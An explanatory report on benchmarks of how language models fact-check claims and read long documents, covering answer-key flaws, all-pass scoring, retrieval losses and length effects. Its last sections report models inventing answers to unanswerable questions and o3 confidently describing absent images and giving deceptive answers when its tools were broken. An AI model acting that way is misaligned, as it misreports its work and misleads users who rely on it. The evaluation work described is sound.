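In the newer test, GPT-4o matched PolitiFact's rating on 27% of claims when it worked from memory. PolitiFact had rated 31% of the claims "false", so always answering "false" would have scored higher. Models designed to reason at length before answering gained little on average. A version of GPT-4o with web search reached 77%, but in 46% of its answers it linked to the PolitiFact article that had rated the claim.

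DeVerna and colleagues then built a searchable collection of summaries of PolitiFact's articles, and gave each model the six that best matched the claim. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 86%, and the version with web search reached 92%. Macro F1 improved by an average of 233% across all models, and GPT-4o's went from 0.26 to 0.90. This measure gives each of the six labels equal weight, and combines how many of a label's claims a model finds with how often the model is right when it uses that label. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* mistakenly describes the 233% as a gain in accuracy.

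DeVerna and colleagues conclude that LLMs are limited mainly by whether they have the right information, rather than by how they reason over it. The experiment cannot support the claim about reasoning, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The right summary was among the six for 98% of claims, and the model then only had to recognise it and copy the rating. In the water example, this would be like attaching a list of the true claims to the report. When the search missed the right summary, the models often chose a rating instead of answering "not enough information".

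The best system's remaining errors also depend on the labels. GPT-4o with search and summaries missed 36% of the "pants on fire" claims but no more than 7% in any other category. The difference between "false" and "pants on fire" is partly how absurd a claim seems, and counting them as one label could raise the system's accuracy from 92% to as much as 97%.

The PolitiFact test therefore mostly measures whether a system can find the right short text, because a person has already interpreted the evidence. A RAND claim comes with a long report and no verdict, so a system that finds the right page can still mistake a qualified finding for a firm one.

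### How far to trust the answer key

*Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) is a closer match to RAND's test. It uses 800 claims from peer reviewers' comments on papers submitted to two machine learning conferences. Five models judged each claim against the paper, choosing "supported", "partially supported", "not supported" or "not determined". They received either the whole paper or passages selected by a search. The three proprietary models, GPT-5-mini, o4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were all compact.

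The researchers made two answer keys for the same 800 claims. For one key, two LLMs read the paper, and for the other they read only the authors' replies to the reviewers. A person settled disagreements between the LLMs. Two people also labelled 300 claims from the reply-based set. As a control, the researchers added 500 claims taken from the papers, which should all count as supported.

| Answer key | Claims | Always choosing the commonest label | Best model, whole paper | Best model, selected passages |
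|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims from the paper itself | 500 | 100% | 87% | 90% |
| Based on the paper | 800 | 45% | 44% | 51% |
| Based on the authors' replies | 800 | 39% | 30% | 32% |
| Labelled by hand | 300 | 36% | 38% | 34% |
| Claims on which the first two keys agree | 175 | 34% | 54% | 51% |

The scores are very low partly because of the answer keys. The paper-based and reply-based keys agree on only 175 of the 800 claims (22%), and two unrelated keys that used each label as often as these do would agree on about 20%. The keys probably agree so little because they measure different things, since authors may concede a point that their paper does not settle, or dispute one that it supports. The models saw only the paper, so their low scores against the reply-based key are poor evidence of how well they read. The hand-made key has nearly the same mix of labels as the reply-based key, so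 it probably has the same problem. The last row is the fairest test because both the paper and the replies support each of its labels. It uses four labels instead of six, and its best score, 54%, is about the same as RAND's.

The wording of the instructions may also have affected the scores. GPT-5-mini was one of the two LLMs that used the paper to label the claims, and its labels matched the final key about 78% of the time. When Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues tested the same model on the same claims with the whole paper, it scored 38%. The first figure is inflated because the key was built partly from the model's own labels, but the instructions also differed. The labelling instructions explained that if a reviewer complains of a missing comparison and the paper does lack it, the claim is supported. The test instructions had no such example and told the model to choose "not supported" when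 the paper lacks the content a claim asserts. A model could reasonably apply that rule to the missing comparison and mark the reviewer's claim "not supported".

The models did much better on the control claims, which are simple and avoid these disputes. o4-mini accepted 87% of them when it had the whole paper and 99% when it had only the paragraph that contained the answer. The researchers also read 150 of the errors that models made on these claims when working from selected passages. In 55% of them, the model had the right passage but did not accept the claim because some detail, such as an exact count, was not repeated word for word. In another 36%, the search had missed the passage. Most of these errors therefore came from excessive caution or failed searches, not from misunderstanding the right passage.

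People do not score 100% on such tests either. In *FinDVer* (2024), two finance professionals judged 60 true-or-false claims about long financial documents and averaged 93.3%, while two computer science students averaged 86.7%. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) uses a human baseline of 82.8% for open questions on company reports, and notes that both people and models confuse one division's figures with the whole company's. Experts are likely to disagree more often over the six labels in RAND's test than over two, so the highest realistic score on that test is probably well below 100%.

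Correcting an answer key is also difficult. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) looked for wrong and ambiguous labels in existing fact-checking tests by running four automated checkers and giving three LLM judges the items where the checkers' answers differed from the key. This method can miss a wrong label if the checkers make the same mistake.

### Newer models

RAND tested baseline systems, and Abdurahaman and colleagues suggest trying newer reasoning models and other ways of supplying the text. These would probably score higher. The test may also be easier than real policy work. The AI that drafted the claims had trouble making them complex, and the researchers recommend adding claims that require comparing several reports. Nobody appears to have published a rerun with the leading models of late 2026, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

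The nearest result for a recent frontier model comes from *VELC-Bench* (July 2026), a simpler test by the industry analyst Dilmegani. It asked models whether a company figure, such as Adobe's quarterly revenue, was correct according to a very long collection of text. The false claims changed the true figure by 8% to 25%. Claude Fable 5 confirmed 90% of 50 true claims and rejected 94% of 50 false ones. It used tools to search a file containing 850,000 tokens of text, so the score reflects the tools as well as the model.

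The two scores differ by only two claims out of 50, which could easily be chance, though Dilmegani says they differ because confirming a figure is harder than spotting a mismatch. The scores suggest that a recent model with search tools would usually catch a wrong leakage figure in the water report. They don't show how the model would handle a correct figure joined to the wrong recommendation, because each claim depends on a single number.

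## Tests that ask questions about long professional documents

The analyst at the water company usually asks an open question, such as what the report recommends for the iron mains and why, rather than checking a finished claim. The chatbot then has to work out what belongs in the answer. Several tests of models now use open questions about company reports, medical records, insurance policies and contracts. The best scores in late 2026 ranged from about 20% to about 90%.

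Differences between models explain little of that range. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1* with 88.7% but scores 19% on Surge AI's *GDP.pdf* leaderboard. The two tests differ in how the model receives the documents, how the test makers chose the questions, and how much an answer must contain to earn credit.

### Short answers from plain text

Artificial Analysis (2025) built AA-LCR (Long Context Reasoning) from 234 documents in 30 sets. The sets average about 99,000 tokens each, roughly the length of the water report. There are 100 questions, 63 of them about company reports. For each question, the model must combine information from several documents, for example to compare a financial measure across companies, and infer something that no document states outright. The model receives the whole set as plain text, so it never has to read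 a chart or a scanned page. An LLM judge decides whether the reply agrees with the official answer. It does not grade the supporting evidence, so a reply can leave out its reasons without losing marks.

Undergraduates wrote the questions and had to make them hard enough that three weaker models, including GPT-4o-mini, answered them incorrectly. The students had no access to the leading models of the time, so they could not pick questions that targeted those models' particular weaknesses.

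Human testers who worked from the same documents typically got 40% to 60% of the questions right at the first attempt. OpenAI's o3, the best model when the test was launched in August 2025, got 69%. This does not show that o3 read better than a professional, because many of the testers were probably undergraduates and one set of documents takes about five hours to read at 250 words a minute. The testers mostly accepted the official answers once they saw them, which suggests that the questions were fair but laborious.

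As of November 2026, Kimi K3 scored 88.7%, Step 5 Preview 88.3% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 86.3%, differences too small to mean much on 100 questions. These scores are for version 1.1, which, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, corrects 16 answer keys, adds instructions that clarify the grading, and uses GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge. GPT-5.6 Luna replaced an older Qwen model in August (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

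Sixteen corrections in 100 questions could change the scores a lot. In the extreme case where all 16 old keys were plainly wrong, a perfect reader would have scored only 84% on the original version. o3's 69.3% would then have come entirely from the 84 sound questions, of which it would have answered 82.5% correctly. The corrections would account for most of the apparent 19-point rise, leaving only about 6 points for better models, clearer instructions and the new judge. Some of the corrections were probably smaller than that, so the real improvement is likely to be larger, but it can't be calculated from the two scores alone.

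A user may infer that a leading model will usually answer correctly when given about 100,000 tokens of clean text and a question with one definite answer, even if the evidence is scattered through the text. At this level of difficulty, it will still be wrong about one time in nine.

### Accurate but incomplete answers

The questions in the medical test MLCR-AA rarely have a one-line answer. Wisedocs, a company that makes software for reviewing medical claims, wrote ten invented cases of 25,000 to 64,000 tokens, each with 50 to 150 summaries of medical visits. Wisedocs' *Benchmarking LLMs For Medical Document Work* sorts the questions into six tiers. The easiest ask for facts such as the date of an injury. An expert question might ask why the claimant has not been able to return to work, which no single entry in the record answers. Artificial Analysis uses 60 private questions from the hardest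 tiers and runs each one three times per model.

Three LLM judges grade each answer on two measures. Under the definitions that Artificial Analysis uses, an answer is accurate if most of the judges find no claim that contradicts the record. It is complete if most of them find that it

- answers every part of the question,
- does not contradict the conclusion of the expert's reference answer, and
- names any gap in the record that forms part of that conclusion or leads to it.

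If a chatbot is asked whether the patient formally refused surgery, and nobody recorded a refusal, a complete answer has to include that fact. In the water example, a chatbot's answer could be accurate but incomplete if it correctly reported the advice to lower the pressure and left out the fire service's objection.

In Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, a different model led on each of three measures in November 2026. GPT-6.2 Sol had the highest accuracy (98.9%), Claude Sonnet 5.5 the highest completeness (64.8%), and Claude Fable 5.2 the highest pass rate (43.9%). An answer passes only if most of the judges find it both accurate and complete.

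Only about two of GPT-6.2 Sol's 180 answers contradicted the record. The model was not among the top three for completeness, so it scored at most 61.1%, and at least 38.9% of its answers were incomplete. Some of these may have failed because they reached a different conclusion from the expert's, but with so few contradictions, most probably left something out. Accuracy was also higher than completeness in an earlier round, Wisedocs' *MLCR v1.1* from August 2026, where GPT-5.6 Terra scored 93.7% for accuracy and 33.9% for completeness. In that round, 26 model configurations exceeded 80% for accuracy, but only three did for completeness.

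Omission is therefore the more common failure on this test, at least for the most accurate models. The instructions may contribute to this, because they normally ask for one paragraph per part of the question.

More thorough models have a different problem, which is that including more details gives them more chances to get one wrong. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave complete answers 64.8% of the time but passed only 41.7% of the time. About 23% of its answers therefore failed even though most judges found them complete. Most of these probably failed because they also contained a claim that contradicted the record, though some may have failed because the judges split in a way that left no majority for both measures.

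These scores depend heavily on how the answers are graded. Between August and November, the best completeness score fell from 86.1% to 64.8% and the best overall score from 64.4% to 43.9%. The scores fell because Artificial Analysis changed the judges and the definitions, not because the models became worse. For example, the August rules also rejected any answer more than five times as long as the expert's.

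Judge models can disagree a great deal even when they follow the same rules. When Wisedocs reworded the instructions, agreement on accuracy between a Claude judge and a GPT judge rose from 12.9% to 62.3% in a calibration sample. Whether completeness is 65% or 85% therefore deserves little weight. The finding that leading models omit things more often than they contradict the record is more reliable, because it appears under both sets of rules.

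For someone reviewing a medical file, this means that an answer can be correct in every sentence and still be unsafe to rely on because it leaves something out. Checking each sentence against the record would not reveal the omission. The scores are weak evidence of how models handle simple lookups, which Artificial Analysis leaves out, or messy real files, since the cases are tidy summaries.

### Original PDFs and expert grading lists

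Unlike AA-LCR, *GDP.pdf* (Garre, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can read the original file. The researchers work at Surge AI, which supplies AI developers with training data and tests. Professionals in ten fields wrote the 100 questions from their own work, and each question concerns a PDF such as a lease, an insurance policy or a floor plan. For each question, an expert listed yes-or-no criteria covering the facts an answer must contain and the claims it must not make. Artificial Analysis counts 4,592 pages and 1,275 criteria in the test, or about 46 pages and 13 criteria per question.

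A model passes a question only if its answer meets every criterion. In July 2026, the best of 17 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 30.7% of questions, averaged over five runs. By November, GPT-6.1 Sol led Surge AI's leaderboard with 35%. The newer Claude Fable 5.1 scored 27.6%, slightly below Fable 5's 29.8%. Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark* reports a best score of 33.4% from a separate run, but its scores are not directly comparable because that run used a different judge and gave models extracted text along with the page images.

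Garre and colleagues found that most errors fell into a few patterns.

| Error | Case from the test |
|---|---|
| Misaligned table | Asked how an employee's plan costs change with a new dependant, one model used the wrong length-of-service band, and another found the right band but gave numbers that are not in it |
| Misread chart | Models found the right graph on a datasheet, but gave values far from its curves |
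| Skipped footnote | Asked for the first five companies to offer paid bereavement leave, most models ignored a footnote that changes Mastercard's date and removes it from the list |
| Skipped exclusion | After a collision with a motorhome that someone lived in, models granted insurance cover that the policy's exclusions take away |
| Superseded text | Models quoted sections of a deed that an amendment had replaced |
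| Miscounted symbols | Models miscounted windows because they did not connect the schedule on one page to the floor plan on the next |
| General knowledge over the document | Every model recommended a type of drill bit for a titanium alloy pipe that the document advises against |

Several of these errors are hard for a user to notice. If a model cites the insurance policy's main promise of cover, a user who looks up the clause will find it, but a different clause decides the claim. Length was a poor guide to difficulty, and some of the hardest questions were a single line about one table or figure. Experiments that vary the length of a document can test this more directly.

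One healthcare question illustrates the grading. The model receives a research review of the Ehlers-Danlos syndromes (EDS), a group of inherited connective tissue disorders. It must identify which type or types are associated with mutations in the TNXB gene and explain what distinguishes them. The main answer is classical-like EDS, in which patients completely lack the protein tenascin-X.

Ten criteria list what the answer must contain. It must name that type, the missing protein and the mutations responsible, and give four common features: unusually mobile joints, soft skin, stretchy skin and easy bruising. It must also say that patients lack the scars typical of classical EDS, that inheritance is recessive, and that partial loss of the gene's function is linked to features of another type, hypermobile EDS. Under the eleventh criterion, the answer must not present CAH-X, a related syndrome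 that also involves an adrenal disorder, as a separate type of EDS.

Artificial Analysis publishes an answer by Gemini 3.5 Flash that meets the first ten criteria but fails the eleventh, because it lists CAH-X under the heading "Associated EDS Subtypes". The answer meets 91% of the criteria but earns no all-pass credit. A doctor might consider the error minor, since the answer correctly describes CAH-X as a contiguous gene syndrome. All-pass scoring treats it the same as missing one exclusion in the motorhome case, which turns a refusal of cover into a payment.

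### What all-pass scoring does to a score

Small error rates compound over a long answer, as in the earlier example of a reply with 20 statements. If a model has a 90% chance of meeting each of ten independent criteria, its chance of meeting all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With 13 criteria, the average for GDP.pdf, the chance is about 25%.

Surge AI published both kinds of score for an earlier group of models. GPT-5.5 met 76.8% of the criteria on average and passed 25% of the questions. Claude Opus 4.8 met 76.9% of the criteria and passed 23% of the questions. The two models rank in opposite order on the two measures, but the differences are too small to matter in practice.

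The gap between GPT-5.5's two scores also shows that its errors were not independent. If they had been, a model that met 77% of the criteria would have passed only about 3% of 13-criterion questions. It passed 25%, so its errors must have clustered in some questions and left others clean. Its average score on the questions it failed follows from the two published figures:

(76.8 − 25) / 75 ≈ 69%

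A failed answer therefore missed about four criteria out of 13 on average. Some failed answers, like the EDS one, came close to passing, but the typical one needed more than a small correction.

The per-criterion score estimates how much of the needed material an answer contains, so it suits someone who will check and rewrite every point. Someone who will use the answer unedited needs the all-pass score, although an expert's list may include points they don't need.

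### What selecting hard questions does

Garre and colleagues kept a question only if at least two leading models had seriously failed it, for example by giving a wrong final answer, missing decisive evidence or inventing a claim, so neither score is an everyday error rate. They acknowledge that the pass rates describe deliberately difficult tasks, not professional document work in general.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose three models each answer 90% of ordinary questions correctly, and their failures are independent. Out of 1,000 candidate questions, all three will fail about one, and exactly two will fail about 27. If a test used only those 28 questions and the models repeated their answers, they would get 27 of 84 answers right, an average of 32%, even though they answer 90% of ordinary questions correctly.

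The score is also compatible with much worse performance, since the selected test could produce a similar score even if the models had failed half of the candidate questions. To estimate how often the models fail in everyday use, we would need to know how many candidates the researchers discarded and how often the models fail the same ones. Models released after the selection have a slight advantage, because the researchers did not choose questions that those models had failed.

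RAND's test of claims about policy reports, described in the previous section, does not use this filter, but it measures a different task, so it cannot provide the missing rate either.

Garre and colleagues argue that their scores do not support unsupervised use. The examples are better evidence for this than the percentages. The questions come from real jobs, so an insurer or an HR department will sometimes have a similar one, and the model may then give a confident but wrong answer. Users can infer from these results which pages to check again (those with merged table cells, footnotes, exclusions, amendments or drawings), but not how often a model will answer ordinary questions incorrectly.

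### Errors that no criterion mentions

A grading list catches only the errors its author foresaw. The judge in GDP.pdf does not see the PDF, so an answer that meets every criterion passes even if it contains an invented clause that the list doesn't cover.

Later tests partly close this gap. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) sets 70 workplace tasks on spreadsheets and uses a judge that can open the file. When a task calls for a list, some criteria require the answer to include every item and nothing else. The best of 20 model configurations, Gemini 4 Argon, met every criterion in 38.3% of attempts, and the median configuration did so in 19.3%. The models' work was unreliable even though they could search and calculate with spreadsheet tools.

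Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a test of legal work, goes further and checks the whole output for invented material. Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, supplied 120 private tasks in 24 areas of practice. In a public example, a model must review the contracts of a company for sale, find the clauses that a change of ownership would trigger, and write a report for the deal team. The grading lists are much longer than those in GDP.pdf, with 44 to 90 criteria per task and a median of 55.

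Three LLM judges each check the work against the list of criteria. Separately, one model checks the finished work for hallucinations, which are statements that contradict the case documents, content wrongly attributed to them, or specific claims about the case that have no basis in them. A second check discards doubtful findings. A single hallucination that would mislead a reader on a point of substance reduces the score for the task to zero. Otherwise, the score is the share of judges who find that the work meets every criterion.

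Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* gives these results for early December 2026:

| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (Max) | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

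Muse Spark 1.3 met the largest share of criteria among the top 15 entries, but it averaged more than one material hallucination per task. A firm that looked only at the criteria would have preferred it to Astra for Law, which had about one in every 33 tasks.

The version that Artificial Analysis launched in July had no such penalty. *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 led then with 14.2%, while meeting 93.6% of the criteria. The rise to 20.8% does not measure progress, because the tasks, judges and scoring rule have all changed.

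Hallucinations explain little of Astra for Law's low score. At 0.03 per task, material hallucinations can have made it fail at most about 3% of the tasks. Nearly all its other failures come from unmet criteria. Meeting 94.4% of a 55-item list leaves about three items unmet, and all-pass scoring gives no credit for the other 52. Artificial Analysis also publishes rates that allow one or two missed criteria, which are more relevant to a lawyer who plans to revise the draft.

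For a lawyer, the results suggest that the best systems write a fairly full first draft that seldom misstates the case file, but that about four drafts in five still lack something an expert would require. The results don't establish that the legal authorities in a draft are sound, because the hallucination check leaves out citations to court decisions and statutes. A draft could cite a case that does not exist and still avoid the penalty.

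## Experiments on why models misread a document they have

Tests such as AA-LCR and GDP.pdf differ in too many ways to show what makes a model misread a document. One way to find a cause is to keep the question and the sentence that answers it the same, and vary only the amount of unrelated text around that sentence. If accuracy falls as the text grows, length is the cause.

### Length, position and decoys

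*Lost in the Middle* (2023) found that models used information less reliably when it was in the middle of a long input than when it was near the beginning or end. In a simpler common test, called "needle in a haystack", someone hides one sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks the model about it. Many models now get almost perfect scores on this test, partly because the question usually repeats words from the hidden sentence.

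In *Context Rot* (2025), Hong, Troynikov and Huber ran a harder version of this check on 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 models. They used eight input lengths and put the needle, the sentence containing the answer, in 11 different positions. One question asked for the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate, and the needle said it was to write every week. Accuracy fell as the input grew, but the needle's position made no notable difference. The three researchers work at Chroma, which develops retrieval for AI applications, so they have a commercial interest in showing the limits of long inputs.

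They then added decoys, such as writing advice from a college professor, or the worst advice from the same classmate. One decoy lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, with larger drops in longer texts. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 tended to reply that they could not find an answer, while the GPT models more often gave a wrong answer confidently.

A professional report contains many figures that a model could mistake for the one it needs. The water report gives 23% for 2024 next to 26% for 2019, and may also give a target and the figures for neighbouring networks. If the analyst also attaches last year's edition, it could mislead the model more than the same amount of unrelated text would.

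The evidence is mixed on whether an answer's position in a document affects accuracy. *LaRA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that models from 2024, when given the full text, were less accurate when the answer was closer to the middle. Chroma did not find this effect. LaRA used older models and harder questions, which were about novels, company reports and research papers, and either difference could explain why the results disagree.

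Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LongBench Pro*, tested 46 models on 1,500 questions about real documents of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Most models did worse on longer documents, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell only from 74.5 to 71.8 out of 100. The documents and questions differ at each length, so the test is less controlled than Chroma's.

LongBench Pro also exaggerates the decline for some models, because its software cut out the middle of any document that was too long for a model's context window. A model with a 128,000-token window therefore never received about half of a 256,000-token document, and its wrong answers about that half are not misreadings. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a million-token window, so the cut did not affect it.

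Li and colleagues found the same flaw in an older test and tried a remedy. They split each text into parts that fitted the window and asked a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, about each part separately. The model could decline if a part held no answer, and they chose among the remaining answers by vote. On the multiple-choice questions, its accuracy rose from 67.7% to 87.9%, above the 76.0% that the much stronger GPT-4o scored on the shortened text.

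In LongBench Pro, models scored 7 to 11 points lower on questions that depend on the whole document than on questions about one part of it. Length mattered less for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which lost less than 3 points when the document became 32 times longer.

Claude Sonnet 4 also did much better when it reasoned before answering. It scored 56 with its reasoning mode off and 70 with it on, although the researchers also allowed it a much longer output in that mode. GPT-4o, which lacks such a mode, gained only about 3 points when told to think step by step.

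### A test built from a database

Disputed answer keys can make misreading hard to measure, as Peerify showed. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, avoids this problem with RIKER, a test that starts from the answers. Software fills a database with invented facts, such as a lease's landlord, tenant, monthly rent and dates. Templates then turn the facts into leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations, in varying styles and with some optional clauses left out. The same people appear across the documents, so the agent who closed a lease may also have a staff evaluation.

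Because every fact is in the database, software can work out the right answer to a question such as "What is the total monthly rent across all leases?" and grade the reply without a judge. No language model writes the documents, and anyone can generate a new set with other names, so models cannot have memorised the answers. About half of the questions need one document, 40% need several, and 10% have no answer.

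Roig tested 33 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with 32,000 tokens of documents, 24 of them with 128,000 tokens and 11 with 200,000. Each model answered every question eight times. These are the accuracy figures for four of the models:

| Model | One document, 32,000 tokens | One document, 200,000 tokens | Several documents, 32,000 tokens | Several documents, 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
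| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91.4% | 88.8% | 92.6% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 85.2% | 83.5% | 95.5% | 55.5% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 86.6% | 75.5% | 87.5% | 46.9% |
| GLM-4.6 | 93.6% | 47.3% | 86.6% | 19.6% |

The two Qwen models looked up single facts almost as well in the longest collection as in the shortest, but they became much worse at combining facts. Length may not be the only reason, because a question about all the leases covers 10 leases in the smallest collection and 60 in the largest. If a model read each lease correctly 99% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get a total over 10 leases right 0.99¹⁰, or 90%, of the time, and a total over 60 leases right 0.99⁶⁰, or 55%, of the time. That drop is close to the one in the table, even though the model's accuracy on each lease is the same in both cases.

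GLM-4.6's collapse may also have a simple cause. The largest collection may not have fitted in its context window, which Chen and colleagues list as 198,000 tokens.

Roig presents the test as a minimum standard. A system that can't find facts in tidy, template-written leases will probably fail on real ones, but a good score doesn't guarantee that it will work on them.

None of RIKER, LongBench Pro and *Context Rot* covers the leading models of late 2026. Those models do well on other tests with long inputs, such as AA-LCR, but these tests don't vary the length. Longer inputs probably reduce the newer models' accuracy less, especially on simple lookups, but the three experiments can't show how small the effect now is.

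### Questions in different words

Readers who don't know a report's vocabulary often ask about a fact in words the report never uses. NoLiMa, a 2025 variant of the needle test, uses questions of this kind. In an example from Hong and colleagues, the question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the needle is a statement that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. To answer, the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. Models did much worse on such questions as the text grew longer.

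But NoLiMa tests two things at once. By Hong and colleagues' count, 72.4% of its pairs need outside knowledge, so a model may fail because it doesn't know where the museum is. To isolate the wording, they wrote eight needles for each question, some closer to it than others. They measured closeness with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. For two lists **a** and **b**, the similarity is

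cos θ = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. In the collection of essays, the needles' similarity to the question ranged from about 0.45 to 0.78.

In short texts, the stronger models found even the needles least similar to the question. As the text grew, accuracy fell faster for these needles than for the more similar ones. The models could therefore connect the question to the answer, but did so less reliably when more text surrounded the answer. If the water report calls leakage "real losses", a model may answer a question about "leaks" correctly from a three-page extract but wrongly from all 150 pages.

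### How a search loses evidence

A RAG system has to choose the right passages before the model sees any. In LaRA, whose settings are typical, the system splits a document into 600-token passages, each overlapping the next by 100 tokens. It ranks them by a mix of embedding similarity and words shared with the question, and gives the model the top five.

With these settings, the water report's 100,000 tokens become about 200 passages. The five that the software selects hold at most 3,000 tokens, or about four and a half pages out of 150. Suppose the analyst asks, "What does the report recommend for the iron mains?" The ranking might look like this:

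| Rank | Page | What the passage contains | Does the model see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | The company should lower the pressure before it replaces any iron mains | Yes |
| 2 | 12 | This report reviews the options for the iron mains | Yes |
| 3 | 58 | Replacing all the iron mains would take 30 years | Yes |
| 4 | 75 | Iron mains burst more often in cold winters | Yes |
| 5 | 61 | Most of the iron mains date from before 1950 | Yes |
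| 41 | 4 | "Lower the pressure" means a cut of up to 10%, at night only | No |
| 67 | 90 | Northfield is exempt until its hospital has its own pumps | No |

The chatbot answers that the company should lower the pressure before replacing any iron mains, and cites page 140. The citation is sound, but the answer leaves out the definition that limits the pressure cut to night-time and the exception for one district. Both passages rank low because neither mentions iron mains. Writers usually define a term once and expect readers to remember it, so a definition often shares few words with the questions it affects.

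Splitting the document into passages can also separate related information before the ranking begins. The overlap between passages usually keeps a sentence whole, but the column headings of a long table may end up in the previous passage, leaving the model with 23% and 26% but not the years they refer to.

Even perfect retrieval would not remove all the errors. *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) gave models a prepared set of at least eight passages per question, in random order, so no search was needed. For most questions, the set included everything needed for the answer. The rest tested whether a model would decline to answer when passages were missing, contradictory or cut off. Some questions tested whether models could handle differences in wording, such as whether a ban on electronic devices covers noise-cancelling earphones. No model got more than 90% of the 114 questions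 right.

### Full text against retrieval

LaRA compares the two methods directly. Eleven models answered the same questions, once with the whole document and once with the five selected passages. There were 2,326 test cases, with documents of up to about 32,000 or 128,000 tokens. These are the results for the longer documents:

| Question type | GPT-4o, full text | GPT-4o, retrieval | Average gain from full text, all 11 models |
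|---|---|---|---|
| Find one fact | 87.7% | 82.2% | −5.3 points |
| Reason or calculate | 79.4% | 70.3% | −1.4 points |
| Compare two parts | 64.7% | 40.8% | +14.3 points |
| Recognise that the document has no answer | 56.3% | 67.3% | −22.4 points |
| All four types | 72.0% | 65.2% | −3.7 points |

The overall average favours retrieval almost entirely because of one weak model, Mistral-Nemo-12B, which scored 15% with the full text and 53% with retrieval. Without it, the average difference between the methods shrinks from 3.7 points to about 0.2. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each scored 7 to 10 points higher with the full text.

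Retrieval hurt performance most on comparison questions, and Li and colleagues identify two reasons. Some questions describe one side of the comparison in detail and barely mention the other, so the search finds only the first. Others are too abstract to resemble any passage. For example, "Has the company become more cautious?" resembles neither of the two paragraphs a reader would compare to answer it.

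Retrieving more passages can help. As Li and colleagues raised the number of passages from 5 towards 30, Qwen-2.5-72B kept improving, while the smaller Qwen-2.5-7B peaked partway and then got worse.

LaRA tested only models from 2024 or earlier, and newer comparisons are less clear. In Peerify, models given selected passages scored higher than models given the whole paper on some answer keys and lower on others. GraphRAG has not clearly solved the problem either. Roig's review of earlier work finds that GraphRAG generally does worse than ordinary RAG when answers are graded against a known key, and that GraphRAG's original good results came from an LLM judge that had no key.

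Giving a strong model the full text is therefore the better default when the document fits in its context window, particularly for comparisons. Retrieval is still necessary for collections that don't fit.

### Conflicts and missing answers

What a model learned in training can override a document that contradicts it, as the drill-bit question in GDP.pdf shows. That question doesn't show how often this happens, because nobody varied the document. A controlled experiment would give a model two copies of the water report, one with the real leakage figure of 23% and one with it changed to an unlikely 61%, and ask for the figure each time. A model that answers from the report should say 23% for the first copy and 61% for the second.

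RIKER and LIT-RAGBench avoid such conflicts by using documents about invented people and events, so that a model cannot answer from memory. LaRA renames the characters in its novels for the same reason. These benchmarks test reading more cleanly, but their scores may overstate how well models read documents that depart from common practice, such as an unusual contract or a patient record with an exceptional dose.

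RIKER tests whether models decline to answer when the documents don't contain the answer. It asks about people and companies that appear nowhere in the documents, and about clauses that a particular lease lacks. At 128,000 tokens, models invented answers to between 7.9% (GLM-4.5) and 96.3% (Granite-4-Tiny, a very small model) of these questions. A model can be good at finding facts and still invent answers. Llama-4-Maverick found 83% of the single-document facts but invented answers to 47% of the unanswerable questions.

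In LaRA, models recognised unanswerable questions more often with retrieval than with the full text. Li and colleagues suggest that the extra text distracts models into inventing answers. Another possible explanation is that retrieval often misses the evidence for answerable questions, so a model that sees five unhelpful passages may reply "not mentioned" more often in general. This would raise its score on the unanswerable questions and lower it on the others. When a RAG system replies that "the report does not say", that is weaker evidence that the information is missing than the same reply from a model that had the whole report.

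### When the file never arrives

A model may also answer questions about a document it never received. Hetzscholdt published an essay on this in October 2026, *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, and credited it to Claude. It lists several ways this can happen, including a failed upload, a scanned PDF with no readable text, software that cuts the file short, and a link that leads to a login page. The essay is weak evidence of how common these faults are, but developers have measured what models do when an input is missing.

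OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (August 2025) reported a test in which the company removed every image from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. Its o3 model still gave confident answers about the absent images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. The accompanying system card reported that, with web browsing tools broken, o3 gave deceptive answers 61% of the time, compared with 11% for GPT-5.

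OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks of this kind, removing images or disabling tools and rewarding the model for admitting that it could not do the task. The improvement carried over only partly to other unanswerable questions. On AbstentionBench, which includes questions with false premises or too little information, GPT-5 abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, up from 44% for o3.

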